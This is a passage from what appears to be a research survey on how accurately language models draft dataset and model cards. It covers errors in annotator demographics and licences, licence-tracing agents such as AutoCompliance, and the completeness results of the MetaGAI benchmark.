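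Papers written for machine-learning researchers are no better at describing the people who collected and annotated the data. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues ran the same analysis on 232 papers from the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The track encourages authors to attach a datasheet or similar document, but only 2.59% of the papers profiled the collection team and 2.20% the annotators. In the journal sample, medical imaging papers profiled each team more often than the other papers did, at between 8% and 9%. The share of journal papers that profile their annotators also rose from 1.5% in 2015 to 9.8% in 2023, so a model drafting a card from a newer paper would more often have annotator details to report, correctly or not.

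To validate the system, the researchers read about 1% of the journal papers themselves. They checked whether each paper contained the information and compared their answers with the system's. They did not check whether the system had reported the content correctly, so these figures do not measure the accuracy of card entries. The right-hand column of the table shows the agreement expected from always giving the more common answer, calculated from the shares in the full study.

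| Question about the paper | System agreed with the manual check | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it describe an annotation process? | 83.78% | 58% |
| Does it report how anyone validated the labels? | 72.22% | 54% |
| Does it profile the collection team? | 97.10% | 96% |
| Does it profile the people in the data? | 83.33% | 64% |
| Does it report machine-learning tests? | 97.30% | 91% |

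The 97.10% for the collection team is among the highest figures in the table, but a program that always answered "no" would do almost as well. The results for annotation and for the people in the data are better evidence that the system can find information in a paper. The result for people probably rests on about six papers, since only 16.5% of the sample concerned people.

The system made some of its mistakes about annotation by reading the word too broadly. For example, it treated both counting organisms under a microscope and giving each recording an identifier as annotation. Label validation again had the lowest score, because the system often confused it with checks made during data collection. The larger study used the same model and method as the study of 12 papers, so it does not independently confirm that result. It also gives inconsistent figures, 45.80% and 30.46%, for the share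 of journal papers with annotations that report validating them. The researchers recommend using the extracted data only to study overall trends.

Very little direct evidence shows how often models invent demographics. In the 12-paper test, the two models gave 47 answers about collection teams and annotators. Five were wrong, all from Flan-UL2, and the evaluators judged none of them unfaithful. But even with no invented profile in 47 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Most of the answers were also probably about papers that gave no demographics.

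For some papers in the larger study, the system did report a false profile of the collection team, when the text described the people in the data. This mistake has many chances to occur, since 64.15% of the papers about people profile their subjects. The system could, for example, give patients' ages as those of the doctors who labelled the scans, or give the passengers' nationalities in the ferry dataset as the annotators'.

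Genuine profiles of the collection team are rare, so a few false ones can make up a large share of the total. The system reported a profile in 3.91% of papers and disagreed with the manual check on 2.9%. The share of reported profiles that are wrong could therefore range from none, if the system missed a profile in every disagreement, to about three quarters, if it reported a false one in every disagreement. The manual check covered only about 40 papers, so the 2.9% amounts to roughly one error, which is too few to show which end of the range is closer to the truth.

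The evidence is better for countries. In the audit by Nwatu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini often got the country wrong, partly because it inferred it from authors' affiliations. Those entries concerned the people or places a dataset represents, not its annotators, but they show a later model making the same inference as in the 12-paper test, on many more records. The same inference is likely when a card writer wants to know the annotators' nationality, because nearly every paper lists its authors' addresses on the first page.

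### Do newer models fail on the same fields?

GPT-3.5 and Flan-UL2 are long out of date, but *MOLE* allows a partial comparison with seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read whole papers about language datasets and filled in about 30 fields, choosing from fixed options where possible. The first version of the test reported scores for individual fields. It covered 46 papers, 21 of them about Arabic datasets, so each paper accounts for about 2 points of a field's score. The table shows the scores for ten fields.

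| Field | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Range across seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: free, on request or paid | 97.83% | 97.83% | 89.13–100% |
| Form: text, speech or images | 97.83% | 97.83% | 86.96–100% |
| Language | 89.13% | 86.96% | 78.26–89.13% |
| Whether there is a test split | 84.78% | 82.61% | 71.74–84.78% |
| Type of source, such as news or social media | 69.57% | 63.04% | 39.13–69.57% |
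| Method of collection | 63.04% | 65.22% | 56.52–69.57% |
| Earlier datasets used | 63.04% | 52.17% | 36.96–67.39% |
| Size | 43.48% | 65.22% | 43.48–69.57% |
| Link to the dataset | 47.83% | 43.48% | 36.96–47.83% |
| Organisation providing the dataset | 41.30% | 41.30% | 36.96–45.65% |

Sources and links were weak points for GPT-3.5, and they remained weak here. The percentages cannot be compared directly with those from the 12 papers, because the questions, papers and scoring all differ. The test also has no fields for place of collection, label validation or annotator demographics, where GPT-3.5 failed. It does have a field for the year, but this is the year the makers published the dataset, so a model that gives the publication date is usually right.

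For fields that take a list, such as the type of source, the scoring allowed one difference from the reference, so a model could leave out one source and still get the mark. Even so, GPT-4o failed on 30% of the papers and Gemini on 37%. Names had to match exactly. The same researchers later pointed out that such a rule rejects "SQuAD 1.0" when the reference has "SQuAD v1.0", so the scores for earlier datasets and organisations may be too low.

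Errors about earlier datasets affect how people interpret test scores, as well as who gets credit. If a new test set reuses examples from an older collection that a model has seen in training, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. When a card leaves out the older collection, people choosing a test can't see this problem from the card.

Counting only the answers that *MOLE* marks as present in the papers raises GPT-4o's average from 66.68% to 73.34% and Gemini's from 67.42% to 73.62%. Missing information therefore explains some of the errors, but both models still get about a quarter of the remaining answers wrong.

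Also giving the models the dataset's hosting page did little to improve their scores on the source fields. Scores for type of source rose by at most 4.35 points, and those for earlier datasets changed by between −4.35 and +2.17 points. Licence scores improved most. Scores for size fell for six of the seven models, by up to 6.52 points, because some papers report different numbers from the released data. As with the 48,000 ferry reviews, a model could lose the mark by switching to a figure closer to the current dataset.

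The published version, also from 2025, extended the test to 126 papers, 21 in each of six language groups. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. Recall covers only the fields whose answers are in the paper, while precision also covers fields whose answers are elsewhere. In *MOLE*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 75.23, followed by GPT-4o at 71.38. A keyword-matching program scored 43.89, and choosing among the options at random scored 29.74. The two researchers who made the reference annotations agreed on 85.93% of those they compared, so some of the models' errors may be matters of judgement.

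Keyword matching, a simpler method, also did better on the easier fields. It scored 67.20 on the fields about languages and dialects, where Gemini scored 87.17. On the access fields, which include the link, licence and host, keyword matching scored 34.78 and Gemini scored 69.24. Gemini's lead was larger on the access fields, but its drafts were still more likely to be wrong there.

*MeXtract* (Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem, 2025) added 21 papers about models and tested two more large systems, Grok 4 and Kimi K2, which scored 81.47 and 80.66. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.96, which is 3.73 points higher than in the published version of the earlier test. The model has the same name in both, so at least part of the apparent progress comes from the test itself. Kimi K2 may have had a small advantage because it drafted the reference answers for the papers about models, which the researchers then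 reviewed.

The new scoring gives partial credit, and its effect depends on the field. For a number, the score is 1 − |X − Y| / max(X, Y), where X is the reference value and Y is the model's answer. If a card gives 48,000 ferry reviews and the reference has 45,000, the entry earns 0.94. For a list, the score is the number of shared items divided by the length of the longer list, so naming one of the ferry dataset's two sources earns 0.5. An omitted source therefore lowers the score, whereas the earlier rule could hide the omission.

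Partial credit makes less sense for links. The score measures how closely two addresses match, character by character, so a wrong address on the same website as the dataset can still score high. Alyafeai and colleagues describe links as one of the easier fields, but most models struggled with them in the first test. The change in scoring may explain much of the difference.

They also trained small models on answers that Kimi K2 had produced for 1,889 papers. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 73.23, up from 57.16 before this training. On the papers about models, whose fields were mostly new to it, its score rose only from 59.05 to 60.18. Although this result concerns model metadata, it suggests that training on one template may not help much with fields found only in another. Training on another model's answers can also pass on that model's errors.

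Every model had lower precision than recall, including Grok 4, with 79.87 precision and 83.19 recall. Alyafeai and colleagues suggest that this is because models invent values for fields that the paper does not cover. That would fit the earlier failures to abstain, but the gap does not measure invention alone, because a model also loses precision when it correctly reports that the paper gives no licence but the reference contains one from the dataset's website.

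## Why do models get dataset licences wrong?

The licence was the least accurate field for both models in the test on 12 data papers. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues marked GPT-3.5's answer correct for one paper (8.33%) and unfaithful for five (41.67%), and Flan-UL2's correct for three (25%) and unfaithful for one (8.33%). With so few papers, these rates are very imprecise. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples, is about 1.5% to 35% for one correct answer in 12 and about 9% to 53% for three. The test therefore can't show which model handles licences better, but even 35% would be far below GPT-3.5's average of 81% for all fields.

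Giner-Miguelez and colleagues think the models made these errors partly because they mistook the article's licence for the dataset's, which data papers often leave out. If most of the 12 papers left it out, a program that always answered "not stated" would have done better than both models.

Confusion with the paper's licence may not explain every error. The evaluators judged six of GPT-3.5's 11 wrong answers faithful to the paper. Some of the six may be publication licences that the model copied accurately, but others may be incomplete answers. Besides the licence's name, the system looks for any third party in charge of the licence, the wording that users must include to credit the makers, and any separate rights for the data and for models trained on it. An answer with the right licence but no credit line could have counted as wrong, so GPT-3.5 may have named the right licence in more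 than 8.33% of its answers.

### Five licences around one dataset

A dataset's paper, code and sources can each have their own licence, and the page that hosts the dataset can give another. Suppose the ferry reviews have the five licences below. The paper does not mention the dataset's licence. A volunteer uploaded the reviews to Hugging Face and chose the licence tag, assuming that anyone may reuse reviews posted in public.

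| Where the licence applies or appears | Licence | Main condition | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | CC BY 4.0 | Credit the authors | Notice on the first page |
| Code repository | MIT | Keep the copyright notice | Licence file |
| Hosting-page tag | CC0 | None | Metadata on Hugging Face |
| Dataset | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No commercial use | One sentence in the README |
| Older collection of complaints, used as a source | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Share adapted versions under the same licence | The older collection's website |

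A model that reads only the paper will probably enter CC BY 4.0, although the correct answer from the paper alone is "not stated". If it also receives the repository's licence file, it may enter MIT, and if it copies the tag, it will enter CC0. Each entry matches a real document, but all three would lead a company to believe it may use the reviews in a commercial product, which the makers have forbidden.

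CC BY-NC 4.0 is the correct entry, but it may conflict with the older collection's licence. If the new dataset adapts the complaints in that collection, its makers were required to share it under CC BY-SA 4.0 instead. The card should give the licence that the makers stated and list the older collection's licence beside it, so that readers can see the conflict. The other source, the travel website, may also have terms of use that restrict copying.

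Such cases can be much more serious than a conflict between two Creative Commons licences. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books taken from a pirate library. It circulated under an MIT label, although the books' rights holders had granted no such permission. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. A model that entered "MIT" on the dataset's card would have copied the label correctly, but nobody could have relied on that entry.

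### How accurate are the licences that people record?

People also confuse these licences. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections used to fine-tune language models. GPT-4 helped label the subjects of the texts, but people determined the licences.

For each dataset, the annotators gathered every licence listed on GitHub, Hugging Face, the research index Papers with Code and other pages. They then looked for one that the dataset's makers had applied specifically to the data. They accepted a licence in a GitHub repository only if the repository mentioned or linked it in reference to the data, and a Hugging Face tag only if the dataset's creator had uploaded it. A link in the paper or on a hosting page had to be specific to the dataset and traceable to its authors. If they found no such licence, they recorded it as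 "unspecified".

The annotators then sorted the licences into four categories: commercial use allowed, non-commercial, academic only and unspecified. When a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest. The table compares their results with those on the three sites. The last column, calculated from the published counts, covers only datasets that a site listed under a licence allowing commercial use.

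| Site | No licence listed | Same category as the audit | Too permissive | Commercial licences that the audit confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% | 67% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% | 89% |

After a careful search, the annotators left only 31% of the datasets as unspecified, so most of the missing licences existed somewhere. For that 31%, "not stated" was the right answer, and a model that always names a licence would be wrong about all of them.

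The "too permissive" column includes datasets with no listed licence if the annotators found a licence that restricted commercial use. On Hugging Face, 217 of the column's 505 datasets had no licence listed, so no one had given them a wrong one. The last column is more relevant to a model that copies what it finds. Of the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as commercially usable, the annotators confirmed 176. They found no licence for the data in 164 cases, and a non-commercial or academic-only licence in the other 122.

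Hugging Face less often listed a licence as more restrictive than it was. It listed 107 datasets as non-commercial or academic only, and the annotators found one of these restrictions on 93 of them. A drafting system could therefore give more weight to a restrictive tag than to a permissive one, which needs support from the README or the makers' website.

Mahari and colleagues suggest that contributors often took the licence on a GitHub repository's code to be the data's licence. The models' confusion between an article and a dataset is a very similar error, since it also attaches a genuine licence to the wrong thing.

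The audit has several limits as a human baseline. Five collections supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, and Mahari and colleagues counted some datasets more than once because they appear in more than one collection. One uploader's habit, or one decision by the annotators, could therefore affect hundreds of entries. Mahari and colleagues also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence because the terms forbid using the output to develop competing models. They acknowledge that these terms are a contract, which may not bind people who did not generate the output themselves. Classifying the terms differently would change some of the error rates. The figures also cover only fine-tuning data for text, and all three sites have changed since 2023.

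According to earlier research cited by Jewitt and colleagues, 74.7% of Hugging Face datasets still have no recognisable licence tag. This is higher than the audit's 69%, but it does not show that the situation has worsened, because the audit covered widely used collections and the later figure covers the whole platform.

Even when a dataset has a licence tag, a model may find nothing to check it against. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 2.3% of Hugging Face datasets include both the licence text and the required notices, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. Asking a dataset's makers doesn't always help. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues examined 84 licence discussions on Hugging Face dataset pages and found that 40% of such questions were still unresolved after two years.

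Wrong tags also make it harder to score models. Access to the hosting page raised licence scores in *MOLE*, but if the reference answer comes from the same page, a model can be marked correct for copying a wrong tag. A stricter test would need reference licences from a search like the one Mahari and colleagues carried out.

Their rules could also go into a drafting prompt. The model would have to name what each licence covers and quote the sentence that connects it to the data, or enter "not stated" if there isn't one. This resembles Nwatu and colleagues' stricter rule for countries. For licences, the main drawback would probably be that the model omits some correct ones, because a short README may contain the right licence without the word "data" near it.

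### Agents that follow a dataset back to its sources

If the licence isn't in any document the model receives, changing the prompt cannot help, and the system has to search for the licence. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoCompliance, an agent that searches the web for licences. An agent here is a language model that chooses its own next step, such as which link to open. LG AI Research built AutoCompliance from its own 32-billion-parameter model, EXAONE 3.5.

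Given the address of the ferry dataset's page, the agent would work as follows:

1. It reads the page and extracts the dataset's name. It also classifies what it is looking at, because an entry can be a dataset, an AI model, a piece of software or a website that provides content, among other things.
2. It searches the web for relevant pages, such as the paper and the repository.
3. It extracts the licence terms from those pages, along with the names and addresses of everything the dataset depends on. For the ferry reviews, these are the travel website and the older collection of complaints.
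4. It scores the terms on up to 18 legal criteria, such as whether they allow commercial use and modification.
5. It repeats the process for each source, then for the sources of those sources, until it finds no more.
6. It takes the lowest score for each criterion anywhere in the tree and gives the dataset an overall risk class.

Steps 2 and 3 are the most similar to filling in a card. *Unveiling NEXUS* (Sohn, Jo and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate module for each. Both were trained on synthetic examples, one to navigate web pages and the other to extract information from them. The scoring module was trained on examples labelled by lawyers.

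Kim and colleagues tested the agent on 216 datasets, drawn at random from the 1,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face in June 2024. Five legal experts, each with at least 31 hours of training in similar tasks, searched for the licences and sources, then pooled and discussed their answers to agree on a reference. For the human comparison, five lawyers with at least 20 hours of training divided the datasets among themselves. ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity Pro, two commercial services with web access, received a single prompt for each dataset.

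The measure was set accuracy, the number of items that appear in both the answer and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either:

set accuracy = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

P is the set of items the system gives and G is the reference set. Suppose the agent finds the older collection of complaints, misses the travel website and adds a translation service that the makers never used. One item is in both sets and three are in at least one of them, so the score is 33%. The measure penalises omissions and inventions equally.

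| System | Licence terms | Sources and other dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCompliance | 95.83% | 81.04% |
| Lawyers | 87.73% | 64.19% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 39.81% | 25.00% |
| Perplexity Pro | 22.22% | 28.24% |

The agent took an average of 53.1 seconds per dataset, and the lawyers took 2,418 seconds, or about 40 minutes. Kim and colleagues estimated the cost at $0.29 for the agent and $207 for a lawyer. They based the agent's cost on the monthly rent of one server in constant use, which leaves out the cost of developing the system and checking its results. LG AI Research says on its website, in *About NEXUS*, that licensed attorneys review all the findings and that the company cannot guarantee absolute accuracy.

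The agent found the right licence for about 96% of popular datasets and GPT-3.5 for one in 12, but their tasks differed. GPT-3.5 had only a paper, which often didn't contain the licence, while the agent could open the page that did. Popular datasets also tend to have better documentation, so results for obscure datasets could be much worse. Kim and colleagues scored the licence by comparing web addresses, so a chatbot that named CC BY-NC 4.0 correctly but linked to the wrong page would have failed. The 39.81% for ChatGPT-4o therefore probably understates how often it named the right licence.

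The comparison with lawyers also tested each lawyer alone against reference answers that several experts had pooled their work to produce. The agent matched those answers more often than a single lawyer did, but this does not show that it would beat a team of lawyers, since a team's answers were the standard of correctness. The developers also ran this test on their own system, and an independent test on newer datasets would be more convincing.

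Identifying sources remains a weak point, as it was for models that read only papers. The agent scored 81.04%, so it still missed some sources or added false ones, and the lawyers made these errors much more often.

Kim and colleagues warn that errors can spread through the tree. If the agent misses the older collection of complaints, it won't look for that collection's licence and may rate the ferry dataset as safer than it is. If it adds a false source with strict terms, the lowest-score rule will make the dataset look more restricted than it is. The chance of an error also grows with the number of sources. A dataset with five sources has six licences to find, including its own. If the agent finds each one correctly 95.83% of the time and errors are independent, it has about a 77% chance of finding them all. The real figure could be lower, because the test scored licences only for popular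 datasets, and a source may be an obscure website.

The agent then looked for licence terms for 3,612 datasets and their sources, 17,429 separate items in total, and found them for only 8,072. A manual review attributed the gap mainly to licence information that wasn't available on the web. The agent would therefore have to abstain on more than half of the items, however well it worked.

Of these datasets, 2,852 had licences that allowed commercial use when the agent assessed each dataset alone. Only 605 (21%) still qualified after it included their sources. The other 79% did not necessarily have wrong licences, because the scoring rules put an item with an unclear licence in a middle or high risk class, and one such source is enough to worsen the class of the whole dataset. Some of the 2,247 datasets that dropped out may therefore have a source that states no terms but none that forbids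 commercial use. The result still shows that a dataset's own licence may reveal little to someone planning a commercial product.

Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. They took the licences from declared labels, not from a language model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Many models with a definite licence were trained on datasets without one, and 10% of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of these cases. Having people carefully check the cards for a few hundred widely used datasets could therefore prevent more downstream errors than drafting many thousands of cards for datasets that few people use. The chains cover only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that declare their training data, so the concentration may differ elsewhere.

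### Finding the licence and judging what it permits

The agent's score of 95.83% measures only how well it finds the licence. Its risk classes also depend on judging what the terms permit, which is a separate source of error. An agent can correctly find CC BY-NC 4.0 but misjudge whether a company may use the data for internal research. It can also interpret the MIT licence correctly but apply it to the dataset when it covers only the code.

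Wang and colleagues built LiAgent for the second task. It uses one language-model agent to extract what a licence allows, forbids and requires, and another to repair inconsistencies in the result. It then compares the licences of connected projects and reports a conflict if, for example, a model's licence allows something that its training data's licence forbids.

Wang and colleagues tested LiAgent on 124 software licences and 16 licences written for AI, and on copies with one condition changed, such as from "can" to "cannot". A system that relied on its memory of well-known licences would miss these changes. LiAgent's F1 scores were 88% for the original software licences and 86% for the altered ones, and 89% and 88% for the AI licences. This is good evidence that it uses the text it receives. But they took the licences of real datasets and models from the labels on Hugging Face, so a wrong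 label would lead LiAgent to analyse the wrong text. They reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 by the time of publication. The other 49 include any that developers hadn't answered, so 11 out of 60 is not an accuracy rate.

For standard licences, a fixed set of rules may be enough. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) encoded nearly 200 licence clauses in a rule engine and report that it can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in software applications. If a card correctly lists CC BY-NC 4.0, a program can look up the ban on commercial use without a language model. A person or model still has to read custom licences, which made up 9.6% of the licences in the audit by Mahari and colleagues.

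Neither approach can settle questions that lawyers disagree about. Kim and colleagues note that exceptions for text and data mining in Japan and the EU, and fair use in the United States, may allow some uses that a licence does not cover. The same licence can therefore have different practical effects in different countries.

Experts disagree about what it means when a dataset has no licence. Mahari and colleagues argue that its makers have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat it as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk they accept. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues argue instead that the rights holder keeps full copyright by default. A blank licence field could therefore lead some readers to use the data and others to avoid it. A drafted card should make clear whether the model searched only the paper or also the repository, the hosting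 page and the makers' website, because finding no licence in the paper alone is much weaker evidence that none exists than finding none in any of these places.

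## How much do machine-drafted cards leave out?

A model can avoid hallucinations by writing very little. If its instructions allow only statements that the source documents support, it may leave a field empty or fill it with something too vague to be wrong. Both are omissions if the documents contain the answer. Suppose the paper on the ferry dataset explains how duplicate reviews were removed. A draft that fills this field with "not stated" or "the data was cleaned" contains no invented detail, but the reader won't know whether the same review could appear twice.

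People also leave a lot out of dataset cards, so a machine draft can be incomplete and still be an improvement. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared datasets on four platforms and found very few with more than half of the expected information. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that, in 321 Hugging Face cards, 17% of the sections on how the dataset was created and 9% of those on considerations for using it had at least partial content.

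### Ten models and 2,541 papers

The main evidence on what language models leave out comes from MetaGAI, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Its reference cards draw on three sources, but the tested models receive only the paper. The researchers chose this design because many published models and datasets have no repository or hosting page. The template has 12 broad fields for datasets and eight for models.

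Zhang and colleagues measured the completeness of ten models' drafts on all 2,541 papers. Three language models acting as judges then rated 250 dataset cards and 250 model cards from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, relevance, accuracy, consistency and usefulness. The table gives some of the results, ordered by completeness on dataset cards.

| Model | Dataset cards: faithfulness | Dataset cards: usefulness | Dataset cards: completeness | Model cards: faithfulness | Model cards: completeness |
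|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.33 | 4.06 | 70.2% | 4.50 | 78.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-30B-A3B | 3.45 | 2.88 | 55.7% | 3.80 | 64.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.14 | 3.74 | 55.6% | 4.32 | 21.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 3.93 | 3.39 | 51.1% | 4.10 | 19.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.81 | 3.26 | 46.4% | 3.97 | 73.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.88 | 3.27 | 44.3% | 4.08 | 18.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.18 | 2.49 | 39.4% | 3.49 | 49.2% |
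| Qwen3-32B | 3.40 | 2.65 | 38.6% | 3.72 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 3.18 | 2.53 | 38.3% | 3.38 | 12.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.39 | 2.67 | 28.0% | 3.75 | 32.7% |

On dataset cards, the best model missed about 30% of the fields that the references fill. The 21% that Zhang and colleagues give in their discussion is the same model's figure for model cards. GPT-5-Mini missed 44%, and the ten models averaged 47% completeness. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct may have had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues also used it to select the passages for the reference cards.

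The models' lack of access to the repository and hosting page probably explains only a small part of the gap. Depending on the editing model, 3.3% or 3.9% of the fields in the reference dataset cards came from GitHub alone. Many other fields combined several sources, but a draft gets full credit for a field even if it gives only part of the answer. If the paper contributed to all of those fields, a model that read only the paper could have reached about 95%.

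Some of the blanks may have been correct. The two editing models left different numbers of fields empty, so a draft that filled the same fields as the GPT-OSS references would score at most 87% against the Mistral ones.

The model-card results are harder to interpret. The four commercial models, from OpenAI and Google, filled only 13% to 22% of the reference fields, although the judges gave GPT-5-Mini's model cards the second-highest average rating. The completeness score depends on matching field names, so these models may have scored low because they labelled their answers differently. The six open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less complete on dataset cards than on model cards, but all four commercial models were more complete on dataset cards. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that completeness is consistently worse for dataset cards.

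All ten models came out in 2025, and newer ones may omit less. In the single-pass test by Arda and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left only 2.4% of documented fields empty, although that test was probably easier because the references included only what the paper states. The gap is still large enough to suggest that MetaGAI's 30% reflects its models and instructions as much as the difficulty of the task.

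### Does a more faithful model leave out more?

Zhang and colleagues describe the faithfulness of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as "near-perfect". On their scale, 5 means that the sources fully support an entry, 3 means that they mostly support it, with minor extrapolations, and 1 means that it contains major hallucinations. The model averaged 4.33 on dataset cards, which could mean that two-thirds of the ratings were 4 and the rest 5, or that a third were 3 and the rest 5. At least one rating in six was below 5, and the share could be that small only if all the lower ratings were 1. The model did better on model cards, averaging 4.50, but at least one rating in eight was still below 5.

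The judges also compared the drafts with all three sources, so they could rate an entry as faithful if the repository supported it, even if the model had recalled it from training and the paper didn't contain it.

Models that drafted more faithful dataset cards also tended to fill in more fields. The correlation between faithfulness and completeness was 0.77 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Without the best model it is 0.63, and for model cards it is about 0.21. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between the two, but if that were true across models, the most faithful ones would tend to fill in the fewest fields.

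Stricter instructions may still make a single model leave out correct entries along with false ones. Testing this would require running the same model with strict and lenient instructions and comparing both scores field by field. The closest existing evidence comes from Arda and colleagues, whose cautious triage-and-critique design left about six times as many documented fields empty as the single pass did, but the two designs also differed in other ways.

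### Vague entries and empty fields

The judges gave every model lower average ratings for the dataset cards it drafted than for the model cards, by 0.17 to 0.37 points. The gap was widest for usefulness, at 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.24 for faithfulness. Usefulness was also the lowest of the five ratings for every model's dataset cards. A low usefulness rating means the text is vague or generic, so the judges evidently found the entries uninformative more often than unsupported.

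Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the template and the papers. The dataset template covers privacy, security and maintenance plans, but many papers describe a dataset only briefly because it is secondary to the research. The model template has fewer fields of this kind, so part of the gap comes from differences between the two templates' questions.

Averaged over the ten models, completeness was above 70% for model details and performance metrics, but below 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance. Of these four fields, only maintenance belongs to the dataset template. A model can often copy a test score from a table, but to describe an ethical risk, it may have to connect a remark about consent with a sentence elsewhere about who can download the data, or infer a risk that the makers never mentioned. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that data papers very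 rarely include maintenance plans. People who write cards also tend to leave out social impact and limitations, so machine drafts may help least where existing cards are weakest.

In other fields, a system may omit facts that people usually include. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* also describes MCGenie, which drafts model cards from papers and repository files. It writes "Insufficient information" when it finds no answer. The table compares MCGenie's drafts for 48 models with the cards people wrote for them.

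| Model card section | Empty in human-written cards | Empty in MCGenie's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 29.2% | 52.1% |
| Training datasets | 6.2% | 35.4% |
| Preprocessing of the training data | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Preprocessing of the evaluation data | 75.0% | 41.7% |

A model's makers include its licence and training data more often than MCGenie does, probably because they know these details without looking them up. MCGenie more often filled in the technical procedures that the makers had left out. The human-written cards were a strong baseline, because the researchers had chosen long ones for popular models. The table also shows only whether a section had text, not whether the text was accurate. About 23% of the errors that model judges found in the drafts were plausible additions that the files didn't support.

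A filled field can still lack important details. Zhang and colleagues compared the words that drafts and references used in fields for general information about a model or dataset. The drafts more often used hedging words such as "suggests" and "implying", while the references used more specific terms, including the names of licences such as OpenRAIL. The references also drew on hosting pages, where licences often appear, so some of this difference comes from the source documents rather than the models.

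Comparing drafts from several models won't necessarily reveal an omission. The three models that drafted MetaGAI's references agreed most where they had little evidence and fell back on placeholders. All three had received the same retrieved passages, so if the retriever missed a passage about consent, all three drafts could leave consent out. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly notes that detection methods based on agreement can miss consistent errors. When all three drafts leave the same field blank, a reviewer therefore has reason to check the documents, especially if the dataset's makers usually know the answer for that field.

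### Missing information or missed information?

Zhang and colleagues give two explanations for the models' difficulties. In one part of their analysis, they say the primary driver is that the sources contain too little information about some fields. In another, they instead attribute the incomplete cards to the model's failure to find and combine information spread through long texts.

To support the first explanation, they calculated how often the reference cards had an entry for each field, as a measure of how much the sources contain. They compared this rate with the drafts' BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close each draft is in meaning to its reference. Fields with fewer reference entries tended to have lower scores, and the rate accounted for 31% of the variance in BERTScore. The paper's main text wrongly gives this as 31% of the variance in completeness.

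The 31% estimate is also very imprecise. Its p-value of 0.011 matches a calculation with 20 data points, the number of fields in the two templates combined. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 64%.

If the documents contain nothing about maintenance, the reference field should be empty and is excluded from the completeness score. Scarce information can therefore lower completeness only when the documents cover a topic briefly, such as in a single sentence about planned updates.

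An experiment by Zhang and colleagues is relevant to the second explanation. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct draft 100 cards twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper plus the GitHub README and Hugging Face page. Half were dataset cards. Two doctoral students and three model judges rated the drafts from 1 to 5.

| Rater | Paper only | All sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 4.358 | 4.376 | +0.018 |
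| Annotator 2 | 3.456 | 3.435 | −0.021 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.770 | 3.946 | +0.176 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.304 | 4.226 | −0.078 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.061 | 2.726 | −0.335 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as less than 0.02 among reliable judges. This is true for both annotators and Qwen, but not for Llama, although Llama's ratings correlated significantly with both annotators' ratings. The bigger problem is that the test measured quality, not completeness. The model may have filled in several more fields when it had all the sources, or no more than before, and we can't tell which from the ratings. The ratings also combine dataset cards with model cards, so any benefit specific to datasets would be hard to see.

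The two explanations are compatible. If neither the paper nor the README mentions consent, giving the model the README won't improve that entry, however well the model reads. The small changes in the ratings therefore don't rule out scarce information as a cause. Both explanations can apply to the same field, because a single sentence about consent is easier to miss in a long paper than a whole section.

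A better test would take each field that the reference fills but the draft leaves empty, and give the model only the passage that contains the answer. If the model then filled the field, it had probably missed the passage in the longer text. If it still left the field empty, the passage might be too vague, or the reference entry might include information that the passage doesn't. There is already some evidence that text length isn't the problem for newer models, since Arda and colleagues found that a paper's length had no measurable effect on their single-pass scores.

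### When an empty field is better than a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing partly because of how researchers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains. Scoring dataset cards on completeness encourages guessing even more, because a draft gets credit for a filled field whether or not the entry is right.

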